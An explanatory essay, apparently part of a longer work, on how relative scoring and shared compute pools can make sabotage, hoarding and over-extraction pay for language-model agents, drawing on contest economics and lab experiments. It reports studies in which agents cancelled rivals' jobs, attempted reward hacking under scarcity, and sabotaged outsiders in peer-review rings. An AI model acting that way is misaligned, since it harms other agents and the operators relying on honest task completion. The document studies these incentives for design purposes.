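# Relative Rewards and Shared Resources: When Harming Rivals Pays for AI Agents

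## Relative scores, shared pools and the harms they can reward

Software agents built on large language models increasingly share a code base or computing cluster. A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, based on patterns in a vast body of writing. In a language-model agent, another program turns the model's output into actions, such as running a test or stating a choice in a game, returns the results as new text, and repeats the cycle to pursue an assigned goal. When agents share a workspace, one agent's reward can depend on what another does. Some arrangements reward an agent for damaging another's work or for taking more of a shared resource than it needs. Economists have studied such arrangements among people for decades, but experiments on language-model agents are much newer.

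Suppose two coding agents, A and B, are each preparing a software release. They share a fixed set of test machines that runs jobs in order of arrival, and the operator rewards whichever agent finishes first. Each agent is instructed to look after only its own release, but its account can cancel any job on the system, because operators tend to grant permissions by role and assign work by task. If B is ahead, A can try to work faster, or it can cancel B's test run. This example is adapted from a simulated release system that Kanchi (2026) built in *Permitted but Unauthorized* to see what agents do in this position. In that simulation, the reward depended on the gap between the two agents' scores, not on which agent finished first.

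### Two ways to link rewards

Cancelling B's run helps A in two ways. It sets B back, which improves A's relative score because the operator compares the two agents. This is a link through the score. It also frees a machine that A couldn't use while B had it, so A's next job starts sooner. This is a link through the pool.

Either link can exist without the other. If each agent has its own machines but is still rewarded for finishing ahead, A benefits from cancelling B's run even though it gains no machine time. If the agents share machines but each is rewarded only for releasing on time itself, A gains nothing from B's failure as such. B's jobs still delay A's, however, so A may still want them out of the queue.

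Agents that share a resource can get in each other's way even when they aren't competing. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had coding agents divide up the work on a large project through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, to keep two agents from taking the same one. Agents held the lock too long or never released it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. In a follow-up, Cursor attributed the failure to the agents' poor understanding of how holding a lock affected the others.

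Because the two links are separate, an experimenter can change one without changing the other. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) does this with simulated agents that gather resources from production sites with limited stock (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning). The researchers tested four reward rules, including one that rewarded each agent independently and one that was fully cooperative, and kept everything else the same. The system's results depended strongly on the reward rule.

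Psychologists make much the same distinction for people. *An Educational Psychology Success Story* (Johnson and Johnson, 2009) separates outcome interdependence (goals and rewards) from means interdependence (resources, roles and tasks). In the studies it reviews, people who needed one another's resources but had no common goal focused on getting resources from others without giving up their own, and they sometimes achieved less than people working alone. Sharing a pool can therefore lead people to grab resources even when there is no reward for outranking others.

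### Reward rules and the harms they invite

An absolute reward depends only on the agent's own result. If A scores 70, it receives 70, whatever B scores. A relative reward rises with the agent's own result and falls as rivals' results rise. If the reward is the difference between the two scores and B scores 80, A receives minus 10. A rank-based reward is a relative reward that depends only on the order of finish, as on a leaderboard, so B receives the same reward whether it leads by one point or by fifty.

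Suppose A damages B's work slightly and B's score drops from 80 to 75. A's reward stays at 70 under the absolute rule and rises from minus 10 to minus 5 under the difference rule. Under the rank rule A gains nothing, because it is still second. If the damage lowers B's score to 60, however, A wins the entire prize under the rank rule. The difference rule therefore rewards A for any reduction in B's score, while the rank rule rewards A only when the harm changes the order, and then with the whole prize at once. Whether the harm is worthwhile for A also depends on its downsides for A, including the risk of detection.

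The test machines are a common-pool resource, meaning that many users can draw on them and each unit one user takes is unavailable to the others. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) gives the classic examples of an ocean fishery, a forest and the atmosphere. Pools differ in what happens after use. A test machine is free again once the job ends, a budget runs out, and a fish stock regrows from the fish left in the water. If too few are left, the stock can collapse, meaning that it no longer recovers.

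Three harms recur in the research on such settings. Sabotage means using one's own effort or resources to lower a rival's result in order to gain from it, as when A cancels B's test run to get ahead. Hoarding means taking or holding more of a resource than one's task needs, so that others have less, as when A reserves ten machines for a job that needs two. Over-extraction means that users together take more from a pool than is best for the group or than the pool can replace. For example, if a fish stock regrows by 20 tonnes a year and ten boats each catch 3 tonnes a year, the fleet is over-extracting, even though each boat's catch may seem modest.

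Motive matters in defining sabotage. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) argues that smaller pay differences curb uncooperative behaviour where pay depends on comparison. He defines sabotage broadly, as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another". Read literally, that could include an agent that forgets to release a lock. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) quote this definition in *Sabotage in Contests*, their survey of the economic literature, but narrow it to deliberate acts driven by material benefit to the saboteur. This distinguishes sabotage from several things that look similar from outside.

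Punishment is a response to a broken norm or an unfair act, and the punisher often expects no profit from it. An agent that stops sharing with another that broke an agreed quota may be punishing it. Punishment is harder to distinguish from sabotage when the powerful party writes the norm. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite the Burmese junta's "punishment" of Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won 59% of the vote, and count it as sabotage of a political rival. Spite, which economists also call "nastiness", does not require a material benefit. In money-burning experiments, some participants destroy other people's earnings even when they gain nothing by it.

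Cheating is harder to separate from sabotage. A cheat illegitimately distorts his own performance, a saboteur damages someone else's, and some acts do both. Doping a racehorse is only cheating, but a boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves to sting his opponent's eyes, as Sonny Liston allegedly did against Muhammad Ali, is also committing sabotage. The AI counterpart of cheating is reward hacking, in which an agent subverts its task instead of carrying it out. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated computing cluster where one of two agents could complete nothing unless the other gave way. Every model attempted reward hacking more often in that dependent role. Scarcity can evidently push an agent toward cheating, but this finding doesn't show that an agent would hurt a rival for a better score.

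The practical way to test why an AI agent harms a rival is to remove what it gains from the harm. If agent A keeps cancelling agent B's jobs after A's reward no longer depends on B and A has its own machines, neither relative reward nor competition for shared resources can explain the behaviour. Spite or error is then the more likely explanation.

### Why designers compare agents at all

If relative scores can make sabotage pay, an operator needs a reason to use them. Economists have two good ones.

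Comparing contestants cancels out the luck they share. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, write a worker's measured output as q = μ + ρ + ν, where μ is the part the worker controls, ρ is luck that affects everyone in the same activity, and ν is the worker's private luck. Subtracting one worker's output from another's removes ρ. In the release case, a week of slow test machines delays both agents. Both would score lower against a fixed deadline, but comparing them would still show which is better.

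Comparing two workers cancels their common luck (ρ) but adds the rival's private luck to each worker's own (ν). With σ² for variance, paying a worker by their own output exposes them to noise of σ²(ρ) + σ²(ν), while a contest between two exposes each to 2σ²(ν). The contest is therefore less noisy only if common luck varies more than private luck. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved a general version of this result for employees who dislike risk. Without common luck, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament, but when common luck is variable enough, the best tournament beats them. In a large group, a worker's rank becomes a very accurate guide to their output without the common luck.

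The other reason is the lack of an absolute measure. Lazear and Rosen note that it can be cheaper to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. Firms can pay a salesman according to what he sells, but they cannot easily measure what a senior manager contributes, so managers compete for promotion.

Both reasons have reappeared in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more probable. One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts with rewards of 1,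 0, 0 and 1 average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Adding ten points to every reward would leave these advantages unchanged. As *RePO* (2025) notes, if all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

*OR Else* (2026) explains that the method credits an attempt's advantage to every piece of text the model generated in it. So if an agent's successful attempt included both careful debugging and a command that cancelled a rival's job, the update makes both more likely. The algorithm strengthens any behavior that accompanied a high reward, whether or not it caused the reward or the designer would have approved of it.

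GRPO can start from absolute rewards and compare them only when it updates the model. Some newer methods make the reward itself relative. In *ArenaRL* (2026), researchers at Alibaba argue that open-ended tasks such as planning a complicated trip have no objectively correct answer, and that when a model scores each attempt separately, noise in the scores outweighs the real differences. They therefore rank the attempts against each other. *ArenaFlow* (2026) converts rank directly into reward. With five attempts, the best earns 1, the next 0.75, and so on down to 0, so an attempt can move up only if another moves down. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), on long-form writing, compares independent scores from a judge with a simpler relative reward, the share of head-to-head matchups that an attempt wins.

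These rankings are fully relative rewards, but they seldom leave room for sabotage. The rivals are separate attempts by one model at the same query, and an attempt that cannot reach the others cannot harm them. That protection is lost if the attempts run on shared machines with broad permissions. The subtraction that removes common luck also makes A gain when B fails, so a designer cannot keep the benefit and remove the incentive simply by choosing a cleverer comparison. The designer can, however, control whether A has any means of making B fail.

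### Incentive, behaviour and disposition

The evidence on AI agents needs to show when harming others increases an agent's reward, and whether agents then do it. A calculation can show whether harm increases the reward, given the reward rule, what the agent gives up to act, and the means available to it. Finding out what agents do requires observing them, and their behavior often doesn't match their incentives. Cursor's agents blocked one another with no apparent incentive to do so. Kanchi also found that some models declined a harmful act that was likely to increase their reward, while others with the same incentive went through with it.

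*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates academic peer review. Fifty language-model agents submit papers and review those of their rivals over ten rounds, and every prompt states the rules and the payoffs. Some agents belong to rings of five whose members can favour one another. In two variants of the simulation, ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sabotaged outsiders at 75% and 80% of their opportunities, compared with 12% and 20% for reviewers outside the rings. Those other reviewers behaved much as reviewers did in runs that allowed sabotage but no favours to allies, so the increase was associated with ring membership. Ring members had some incentive to sabotage, since a ring that wants as many joint acceptances as possible gains by keeping outsiders out. But the researchers judge that the sabotage exceeds what this incentive explains, and they liken it to the in-group bias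 that others have found in language models.

A harmful act in a test does not show that training taught it. An agent that cancels a rival's job may be acting on a trained disposition, which is a tendency that training has built into a model and that the model carries from one situation to the next. But the agent may also be working out the best move from payoffs stated in the prompt, following a pattern of rivalry from the human writing it learned from, or misreading what the command does. To blame competitive training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after it, or compare two copies, one trained on absolute reward and one on relative reward. Most people who test commercial models cannot do either. Kanchi could observe only how finished models behaved and makes no claim about why they differed.

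## Theory: when harming a rival or draining a pool pays

Whether a harmful act would raise an agent's reward is a matter of arithmetic, and one short formula covers many cases. Suppose N agents each earn a score, and the operator rewards each agent with its own score minus a fraction k of its rivals' average:

R = own score − k × (average of rivals' scores)

The number k is the weight on rivals' scores. The reward is absolute at k = 0, the pure difference at k = 1, and a mix of the two in between.

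Now let agent A do something that costs it c points and costs one rival d points. A's own score falls by c. The average of its N − 1 rivals falls by d/(N−1), and A's reward rises by k times that amount. The act therefore pays only if

k·d/(N−1) > c

If the act costs every rival d points, the rivals' average falls by the full d and the condition becomes

k·d > c

Take k = 1, and suppose that when A cancels B's test run, A loses one point in time and B loses five. If B is the only rival, A has a net gain of four points. With eleven agents in the comparison, the average of A's ten rivals drops by only half a point, so A has a net loss of half a point. The nine bystanders gain at least as much from B's setback as A does and lose nothing themselves, so each agent has a reason to leave the sabotage to somebody else. But if A can lose the same one point by clogging the queue, and all ten rivals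 lose five points each, A's net gain is again four points.

Adding contestants thus reduces what an agent gains from attacking one rival, but not what it gains from damaging something that all the rivals use. Tests with only two agents, such as Kanchi's simulated release system, don't capture this reduction, so an attack that benefits the attacker there might not do so in a larger field.

In a shared pool, d is the loss per rival. Slowing a queue delays everyone in it equally, however many are waiting. But deleting 100 hours from a fixed budget of computing time would take 25 hours from each rival if there were four, and only one hour from each if there were a hundred, so the effect is again diluted as the number of rivals grows. The term c includes any damage the saboteur does to itself. If A needs the queue as much as its rivals do, it loses d and recovers only k·d, which isn't worthwhile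 for any k up to 1. A can gain only if it is less exposed than the others, for instance because its own tests have already finished.

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, model animals that compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation. In their model, harming others at random is favourable when the victims' loss, multiplied by 1/(N−1), exceeds the harming animal's own direct loss. This is the same inequality as the condition for attacking one rival with k = 1. The fixed number of places makes the reward relative without anyone designing it that way, because one animal's lost offspring make room for another's.

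Earlier theorists had called such harm spiteful. Patel and his co-authors disagree. The animal gets back about 1/N of the room it creates, and harm evolves only when this leaves the animal with more surviving offspring, so the behaviour is selfish in the same sense that sabotage is.

Patel and colleagues' main case is a form of hoarding that some biologists had proposed, in which animals hold "super-territories", larger than they need, to keep others away from resources. In the model the team re-examines, territory size evolves to 1/(aN), where a is the fertility an animal gives up for each extra unit of land and N is the population size. If a is 0.05, territories are two units in a population of ten and one unit in a population of twenty. Taking land just to deny it to others benefits an animal more when there are fewer competitors.

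The operator can weaken the incentive to harm rivals by lowering k. This doesn't weaken the incentive to work, because a point added to an agent's own score is worth one point whatever k is. The drawback is that luck affecting all contestants equally enters the reward with a weight of 1 − k, so only k = 1 removes it completely.

### Contests for a prize

A contest with a prize for finishing first gives the operator no such separate lever. Lazear and Rosen's contestants could only work harder to win. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Dye (1984) and Lazear were the first economists to let contestants also damage one another's results. The survey writes a contestant's expected payoff as

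w₂ + p(e, s)·Δw − c(e, s)

Here w₂ is the loser's prize, which every contestant is sure to get, and Δw is the prize spread, the extra amount the winner gets. The chance of winning, p, rises with a contestant's own effort (e) and sabotage (s) and falls with those of the others. The last term is the cost of the contestant's own effort and sabotage, including the work of hiding the sabotage and the expected punishment if someone detects it. The model assumes that contestants are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff.

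A contestant who sabotages at all should continue until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

(∂p/∂s)·Δw = ∂c/∂s

The left side is the extra chance of winning from a little more sabotage against a given rival, multiplied by the prize spread. The right side is the extra cost. If the spread is $1,000 and the next unit of sabotage would raise the chance of winning by two percentage points, that unit is worth $20. A contestant gains from it if it costs $15, but has no reason to start sabotaging if even the first unit costs $25.

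A contest has something like a built-in k. Adding a point to everybody's score changes nobody's rank, so gaining a point is worth the same as taking a point off every rival's score. With two contestants, lowering the rival's score by a point is therefore worth as much as raising one's own by a point, as it is at k = 1. With N evenly matched contestants, taking a point off one rival is worth 1/(N−1) as much as gaining a point.

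Konrad (2000) first used this reasoning to argue that larger contests favour work over sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider the argument theoretically robust but find little evidence either way. In the one experiment they cite on the number of contestants, size made no difference. But each act of sabotage in that experiment lowered the output of all opponents, so dilution should not occur.

Personnel managers often argue that compressed pay, with small differences between the best and worst paid, reduces disharmony, though it might just as well demoralise the better workers. Lazear still favoured some compression because, by the condition for optimal sabotage, a smaller Δw makes each unit of sabotage worth less, so contestants do less of it. But the condition for optimal effort has the same form, with ∂p/∂e in place of ∂p/∂s, so contestants also work less.

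A small example shows how large this loss can be. Two equal contestants each produce one unit of output per unit of effort and destroy one unit of the other's output per unit of sabotage. Effort e costs e²/2 and sabotage s costs s², so the cost of sabotage rises twice as fast. Let m be what a one-unit lead adds to a contestant's expected prize, which is the prize spread times the resulting gain in the chance of winning. Setting marginal benefit equal to marginal cost gives e = m and s = m/2. After the damage, each contestant has m/2 units of output left, and subtracting the costs leaves m/2 − 3m²/4 per contestant for the organiser and contestants to divide.

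That surplus is largest at m = 1/3, where it is a twelfth of a unit. Without sabotage, the surplus would be m − m²/2, which peaks at half a unit when m = 1. In this example, the threat of sabotage therefore cuts both the ideal prize spread and effort by two thirds. If the organiser kept the larger spread despite that threat, the contest would produce a net loss of a quarter of a unit per head.

Even the best compression of the spread preserves only a sixth of the original value here. The figures would differ with other costs, but the example illustrates why Drago and Turnbull (1991) recommended holding no tournament where sabotage is a serious threat. Smaller spreads generally reduce sabotage. Chen (2003) found conditions under which the spread has no effect on it, though Chowdhury and Gürtler describe his assumptions about output and costs as very restrictive.

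### Who is worth attacking

With more than two contestants, a saboteur has to choose a target. If only first place wins a prize, a contestant has to beat the best of the others. Suppose A expects to score 70, B 80 and C 60, with little uncertainty. A can gain by sabotaging B, but sabotaging C won't win A the prize. The strongest contestant therefore attracts most of the sabotage, a result that Chen and Münster (2007), among others, derive in different models. Shubik noticed the same pattern in 1954 in three-way shooting contests, where the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two both aim at him.

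In Münster's model, talented contestants who foresee the sabotage may stay away, leaving the organiser with a mediocre field. The loss is greatest where the best entry matters most, as in a patent race.

Strong contestants who do enter have a reason to hide their strength. Gürtler and Münster (2010) study contests with several rounds, in which whoever leads after the early rounds is the natural target for sabotage in the last one. A contestant who expects this may work less hard early on to avoid leading. In a later paper they add the assumption that contestants suffer psychologically when others sabotage them, and find that some will help their rivals in early rounds or even sabotage themselves. It isn't clear that this assumption fits a software agent. The 2010 result doesn't depend on it, but does need the lead to be visible and rivals to be close enough to act on it. If agents held back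 in this way, an operator who judged them by their early scores would underrate the strongest ones.

As a remedy, Gürtler and co-authors recommend keeping interim scores secret. This works less well in a series of contests, because contestants can already tell who is strong from the list of past winners.

The choice of target, however, depends on the prizes rather than on ability as such. If everyone except the last-placed contestant wins, a contestant only has to beat the worst of the others, so the weakest rival is the one to attack, as Yumoto (2003) showed. An operator who drops the lowest-scoring agent after each round would create this incentive, and strong agents could work hard from the start without becoming targets.

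The order of play can matter too. In early rounds, it may pay to attack weak players to eliminate them. Amegashie and Runkel (2007) analysed a four-person knockout in which the ablest player may help the weaker contestant in the other semi-final, hoping to meet that player in the final. The other three players do nothing to influence the semi-final they are not in. In contests between teams, the best target may be the other team's weakest member. Gürtler (2008) derived this for teams whose members depend on each other's work and where each member's extra effort brings diminishing returns.

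In a two-person contest there is no choice of target, but the weaker contestant may still work less and sabotage more than the stronger one. Deutscher and co-authors (2013) get this result by assuming that abler contestants get more out of honest work and that work and sabotage are substitutes.

Sabotage counts as a loss in all these models because the contestants' effort is assumed to be useful. When it isn't, sabotage can be beneficial. If employees compete for a promotion by flattering or bribing the boss, the fear of sabotage may discourage them, which Chowdhury and Gürtler count as a gain. They make a similar point about politicians who expose one another's lies. Likewise, if AI agents earned points by gaming a contest's scoring rule, an agent that blocked a rival's exploit might help the operator.

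### Taking from a shared pool

An agent that draws on a common-pool resource can harm its rivals without attacking any of them. Suppose N agents share a pool, each takes an amount x, and each earns

x × (V − total taken)

A unit is worth V when almost nobody is using the pool, and each unit taken lowers the value of all units by one. A computing cluster that slows down for everyone as the load rises behaves roughly like this. The mathematics is the same as in Cournot's 1838 model of firms whose combined output drives down the price. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* interprets that model as a tragedy of the commons, in which competition nearly exhausts the shared resource and leaves each player very little.

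An agent that considers taking one more unit faces three effects. It gains the current value of a unit, V minus the total taken. It loses about one point on each of the x units it already holds, because their value drops. And each rival loses about one point on each of its own x units. Under absolute reward the agent ignores the rivals' loss and stops when the value of a unit has fallen to x. Under relative reward the rivals' loss counts as a gain with weight k, so the agent stops only when the value of a unit has fallen to (1 − k)·x. If all agents behave alike, the total taken is N·x, and solving for x gives

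x = V/(N + 1 − k)

For four agents and V = 100, the results are as follows.

| Situation | Total taken | Earnings per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 50 | 625 |
| Absolute reward (k = 0) | 80 | 400 |
| Half weight on rivals (k = 0.5) | 88.9 | 247 |
| Pure difference (k = 1) | 100 | 0 |

Agents therefore over-extract even without rivalry. With absolute rewards, the four agents already take 30 units too many because each ignores most of the damage it does, and each loses 225 points as a result. If they are compared by pure difference, each also loses the remaining 400 points.

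The total rises from 80 to 100 because the condition for harm is met. When all four agents take 20, each earns 20 × 20 = 400. If A takes 21, a unit's value drops to 19, so A earns 399 and each rival earns 380. A loses 1 point and each rival loses 20. A should therefore not take the extra unit under absolute reward, but under relative reward A gains by taking it whenever k is above 1/20, so even a slight weight on rivals' scores raises the total.

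At k = 1 the pool ends up worthless however many agents share it, because the stopping value (1 − k)·x is zero. Under absolute reward, the damage grows with the number of agents. Two agents take 66.7 units in total, four take 80, and twenty take 95.2. Relative reward therefore adds more damage in small groups than in large ones, because large groups take most of the pool even under absolute reward.

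Relative reward also changes how an agent should respond to a greedy rival. Suppose only two agents share the pool and B takes 60 units. Under absolute reward, A does best by cutting back to 20, which gives A 400 points and B 1,200. Under pure difference, A should take 50. The total is then 110, so each unit is worth minus 10. A loses 500 points instead of gaining 400, but it finishes 100 points ahead of B, which loses 600.

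A's best choice is 50 whatever B does. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, show why for a standard two-person pool game in which each player divides an endowment between the pool and an outside activity. The difference between the two payoffs splits into one part that depends only on A's choice and another that depends only on B's. A therefore has no reason to put less into the pool when B puts in more, which a player maximizing its own payoff would normally do.

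The calculation covers a single round. When a pool regrows, agents who value later rounds can have reason to hold back even where a one-round model rules it out. The calculation also assumes that agents work out their best choice exactly, which people and language models often fail to do.

### Relative reward that nobody announced

Agents can reach the k = 1 outcome through imitation, even if they calculate nothing and receive no relative reward. Suppose the four agents start again at 20 units each, earning 400, and each keeps only what it earns. After every round, each copies whoever earned most, and occasionally one tries a different amount.

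One agent happens to take 21. It earns 399, down from 400, but the others fall to 380, so they copy it. With all four at 21, each earns 336. One agent then tries 22 and earns 330 while the rest earn 315, and again they copy it. This continues until each takes 25 units, when the pool is worth nothing and they all earn zero. The process stops there because an agent that cuts back to 24 earns 24 points, while the three that stay at 25 earn 25 each.

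*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) cites a proof by Vega-Redondo (1997) that imitators in Cournot's market who occasionally make small mistakes end up at the competitive output, where the price just covers the cost. In the pool example, that is a total take of 100.

The general result comes from *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989), which showed that when firms have market power, competition does not necessarily weed out those that fail to maximise profit. Economists had often assumed that it does, a conjecture associated with Milton Friedman. A firm may give up some profit in a way that reduces its competitors' profits even more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

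For two players the argument takes only a few lines. Write π(x, y) for what a player earns by using strategy x against strategy y. Schaffer calls a strategy x* stable in a finite population if

π(x*, x) ≥ π(x, x*) for every alternative x

In words, if one player sticks to x* and the other deviates, the deviator never earns more than the player who sticks to x*, so a player who copies whoever earns more would not abandon x*. The same condition makes x* an equilibrium of a relative-payoff game, in which each player's reward is its own payoff minus the other's. If both use x*, each reward is zero, and a deviator can get a positive reward only by earning more than the player who sticks to x*. With more players, the reward is a player's own payoff minus the average payoff of the others, which is the formula for R with k = 1.

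Duersch and colleagues give a two-strategy example of how bad the result can be. If both players choose A, each earns 4. If one chooses B against A, the B player earns 2 and the A player 1. If both choose B, each earns 0. A player who cares only about its own payoff should choose A whatever the other does. But switching from A to B against an A player lowers the switcher's payoff by 2 and the other player's by 3, so a player who cares only about the difference between their payoffs gains by switching. B is then the only stable strategy, and selection by rank leads the whole population to play B and earn 0.

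A stable strategy does not always exist. In games like rock-paper-scissors, every strategy loses to another, and selection can keep cycling from one to the next.

Imitation is hard to beat, so cleverer rules may not soon replace it. *Unbeatable Imitation* grew out of an experiment in which people played Cournot's game against several computer programs. On average, the people easily beat every program except the one that copied the more successful player. The paper proves that in many two-player games, including the pool game, an imitator never falls behind by more in total than the largest gap possible in a single round, even against an opponent who knows exactly what it will do. It calls imitation "essentially unbeatable", though this result protects the imitator's rank but not its earnings.

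Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, found that the "spiteful" element in stable behaviour grows as the population shrinks. In a very large population, harming a few rivals barely lowers the average that the saboteur must beat. But *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains that in a large population that mixes freely, those who take too much from the pool still do better than those who hold back, because they benefit from others' restraint without holding back themselves. If agents from such a population met at random in groups of four, selection would lead them towards a total take of 80 instead of 100.

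Selecting the best-performing AI agent can reward harming rivals if the agents being compared also affect one another. A developer might run five versions of an agent on the same cluster, keep the one that finishes the most jobs and copy it for the next round. Even if each version is told only to finish its own jobs, one that slows the other four by hogging machines can win with fewer finished jobs than it would have had by sharing. If each version runs alone on an identical cluster, none can slow the others, so the same rule favours the version that finishes the most jobs on its own.

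Selection can make contestants waste effort as well as harm rivals. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports that, when contests are costly to enter, players whose strategies are stable in Schaffer's sense enter more often and exert more effort than players who maximise their own payoff. Together they can spend more than the prize is worth.

Relative reward can also arise when an operator revises the terms later. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008), in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, analyse a team of two whose employer can observe only whether the joint project succeeds, so there are no individual scores to compare. Each member gets a bonus for success. If the employer fixes the bonuses in advance, each member does best by helping the other as much as possible.

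The result reverses if the employer sets the bonuses after seeing how productive each member has become. If A sabotages B, A becomes the cheaper source of success, so the employer relies more on A and raises A's bonus to get more work out of it. In the model, this gain outweighs the harm to the project, and both members sabotage each other as much as they can. Bose and colleagues propose that the employer commit to equal pay. The employer can still change the amount but cannot favour one member, so neither gains by making the other look worse. An operator who periodically moves computing budget towards whichever agent looks more productive is in the same position as this employer.

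### When relative reward does no harm

Relative reward doesn't make harm inevitable. If an agent has no way to lower a rival's score, d is zero and the size of k doesn't matter. Lazear suggested placing contestants in separate locations, and separate machines and narrow permissions do the same for software. Partial separation also helps. Chen (2005) studied firms that consider outside candidates for a promotion. Employees can outperform outsiders but can't sabotage them, so outside candidates make honest work more valuable relative to sabotage.

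Where the means exist, a high enough cost has the same effect. If the operator detects an act with probability q and imposes a penalty F, the expected cost rises from c to c + q·F. In many contests the heaviest penalty available is to take away the prize, which deters some contestants much more than others. Suppose sabotage raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If detection means losing the prize, sabotage is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one in six. For an outsider whose chance would rise from 5% to 15%, the threshold is two in three, because the outsider would probably have lost anyway and so has little to forfeit.

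Penalties deter rule-breaking more strongly when the prize a caught contestant forfeits goes to another contestant. Curry and Mongrain (2009) showed this for cheating, and Chowdhury and Gürtler extend the reasoning to sabotage. An honest contestant may receive the prize when a saboteur is caught, and gives up that chance by joining in the sabotage.

Under a rank-based reward, a large gap between A and a rival also protects the rival, because A gains nothing from harm that leaves the order unchanged. The theory that leaders hold back depends on this, since sabotage in the last round is pointless once nobody can catch the leader. A handicap that brings contestants closer together removes this protection, and under a difference reward the gap never protects the rival.

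A shared pool is harder to protect with these measures, because agents can do harm through ordinary, permitted use. In the example with k = 1, four agents empty the pool without cancelling any job or exceeding any permission, so an operator who looked only for hostile acts would find none.

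## Sabotage among people paid by rank

Economists have tested the theory of sabotage mostly in laboratories, because people who sabotage colleagues at work hide what they do. In a laboratory, researchers can set the prizes and record every harmful act. But the participants are usually students who play for about 20 euros, risk no job or reputation, and are explicitly given harm as one of a few options. These experiments can therefore show what makes sabotage rise or fall, but not how common it is in real workplaces.

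### More sabotage for a bigger prize

Harbring and Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009, revised for a journal in 2011) tested the effect of the gap between the larger and smaller prizes. In the experiment, 336 students played in groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds, with one student as employer and three as workers. Each worker chose a level of effort, which raised his own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of both other workers. Both cost money, and sabotage cost more per unit. A random draw then raised or lowered each worker's output by up to 60 units, and the worker with the highest output won the larger prize.

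The employer could set the spread at five levels, from 0 to 192 points, without changing the total wage bill. In earlier experiments, a larger winner's prize also raised the workers' total pay, so nobody could tell whether they were responding to the wider spread or to the higher total pay.

For the smaller wage bill, the table compares the model's predictions for people who care only about money with the researchers' regression estimates for a worker halfway through a session.

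| Prize spread | Effort, predicted | Effort, estimated | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 5 |
| 48 | 14 | 28 | 4 | 9 |
| 96 | 28 | 34 | 8 | 10 |
| 144 | 42 | 39 | 12 | 11 |
| 192 | 56 | 42 | 16 | 13 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the spread, as Lazear had argued, but less than the model predicts. Each extra point of spread added 0.041 units of sabotage (predicted: 0.083) and 0.110 units of effort (predicted: 0.292).

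People clearly sabotaged less than the model predicts only at the largest spread. At small spreads they sabotaged more than it predicts, and they sabotaged even under equal pay, when it cost them money and could not earn them any. Some of the sabotage under equal pay may be spite, and some may be error. Nobody can choose less than zero sabotage, so careless choices can only raise the average.

Unequal prizes raised effort much more than output. Averaged over all rounds of the main treatment, effort rose from 24.9 units under equal pay to 37.9 under unequal prizes. But sabotage also rose, from 5.7 units to 11.0, and each unit reduced two people's output. Output per worker therefore rose only from 13.6 to 16.0.

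Employers seem to have understood that unequal prizes encourage sabotage. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, they offered unequal prizes about 85% of the time when workers could not sabotage each other, compared with 59% when they could. Falk, Fehr and Huffman found the same tendency in 2008 in a harsher game, where sabotage destroyed all of a rival's output.

The employers chose the spreads, so groups did not receive contracts at random, and part of the pattern could reflect differences between the groups. Still, Chowdhury and Gürtler list several other experiments in which sabotage rose with the spread. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2009 experiment since 2020, or to have done a meta-analysis of this literature.

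### When rivals judge the work

Choosing a number labelled "sabotage" bears little resemblance to office life, where people are more likely to belittle a rival's work than to destroy it. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007; published in a journal in 2010) describes an experiment on this milder form of sabotage. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. They then counted each other's envelopes and rated their quality on a scale from 0 to 1, as did a supervisor. Afterwards a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the outcome also counted and rated the envelopes, so the researchers could check how honest the students had been.

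Students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some sessions they received nothing more. In others, the most productive student, as judged by the supervisor alone, also received $25. In the rest, the $25 bonus went to the student with the highest average across the supervisor's assessment and those of the seven rivals.

| Envelopes per student | Piece rate | Contest, supervisor decides | Contest, rivals' reports count |
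|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Credited by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised production by about one envelope when only the supervisor's assessment counted. When rivals' assessments counted, production was lower than with no bonus. The rivals also credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did, a gap of about a fifth of the true value.

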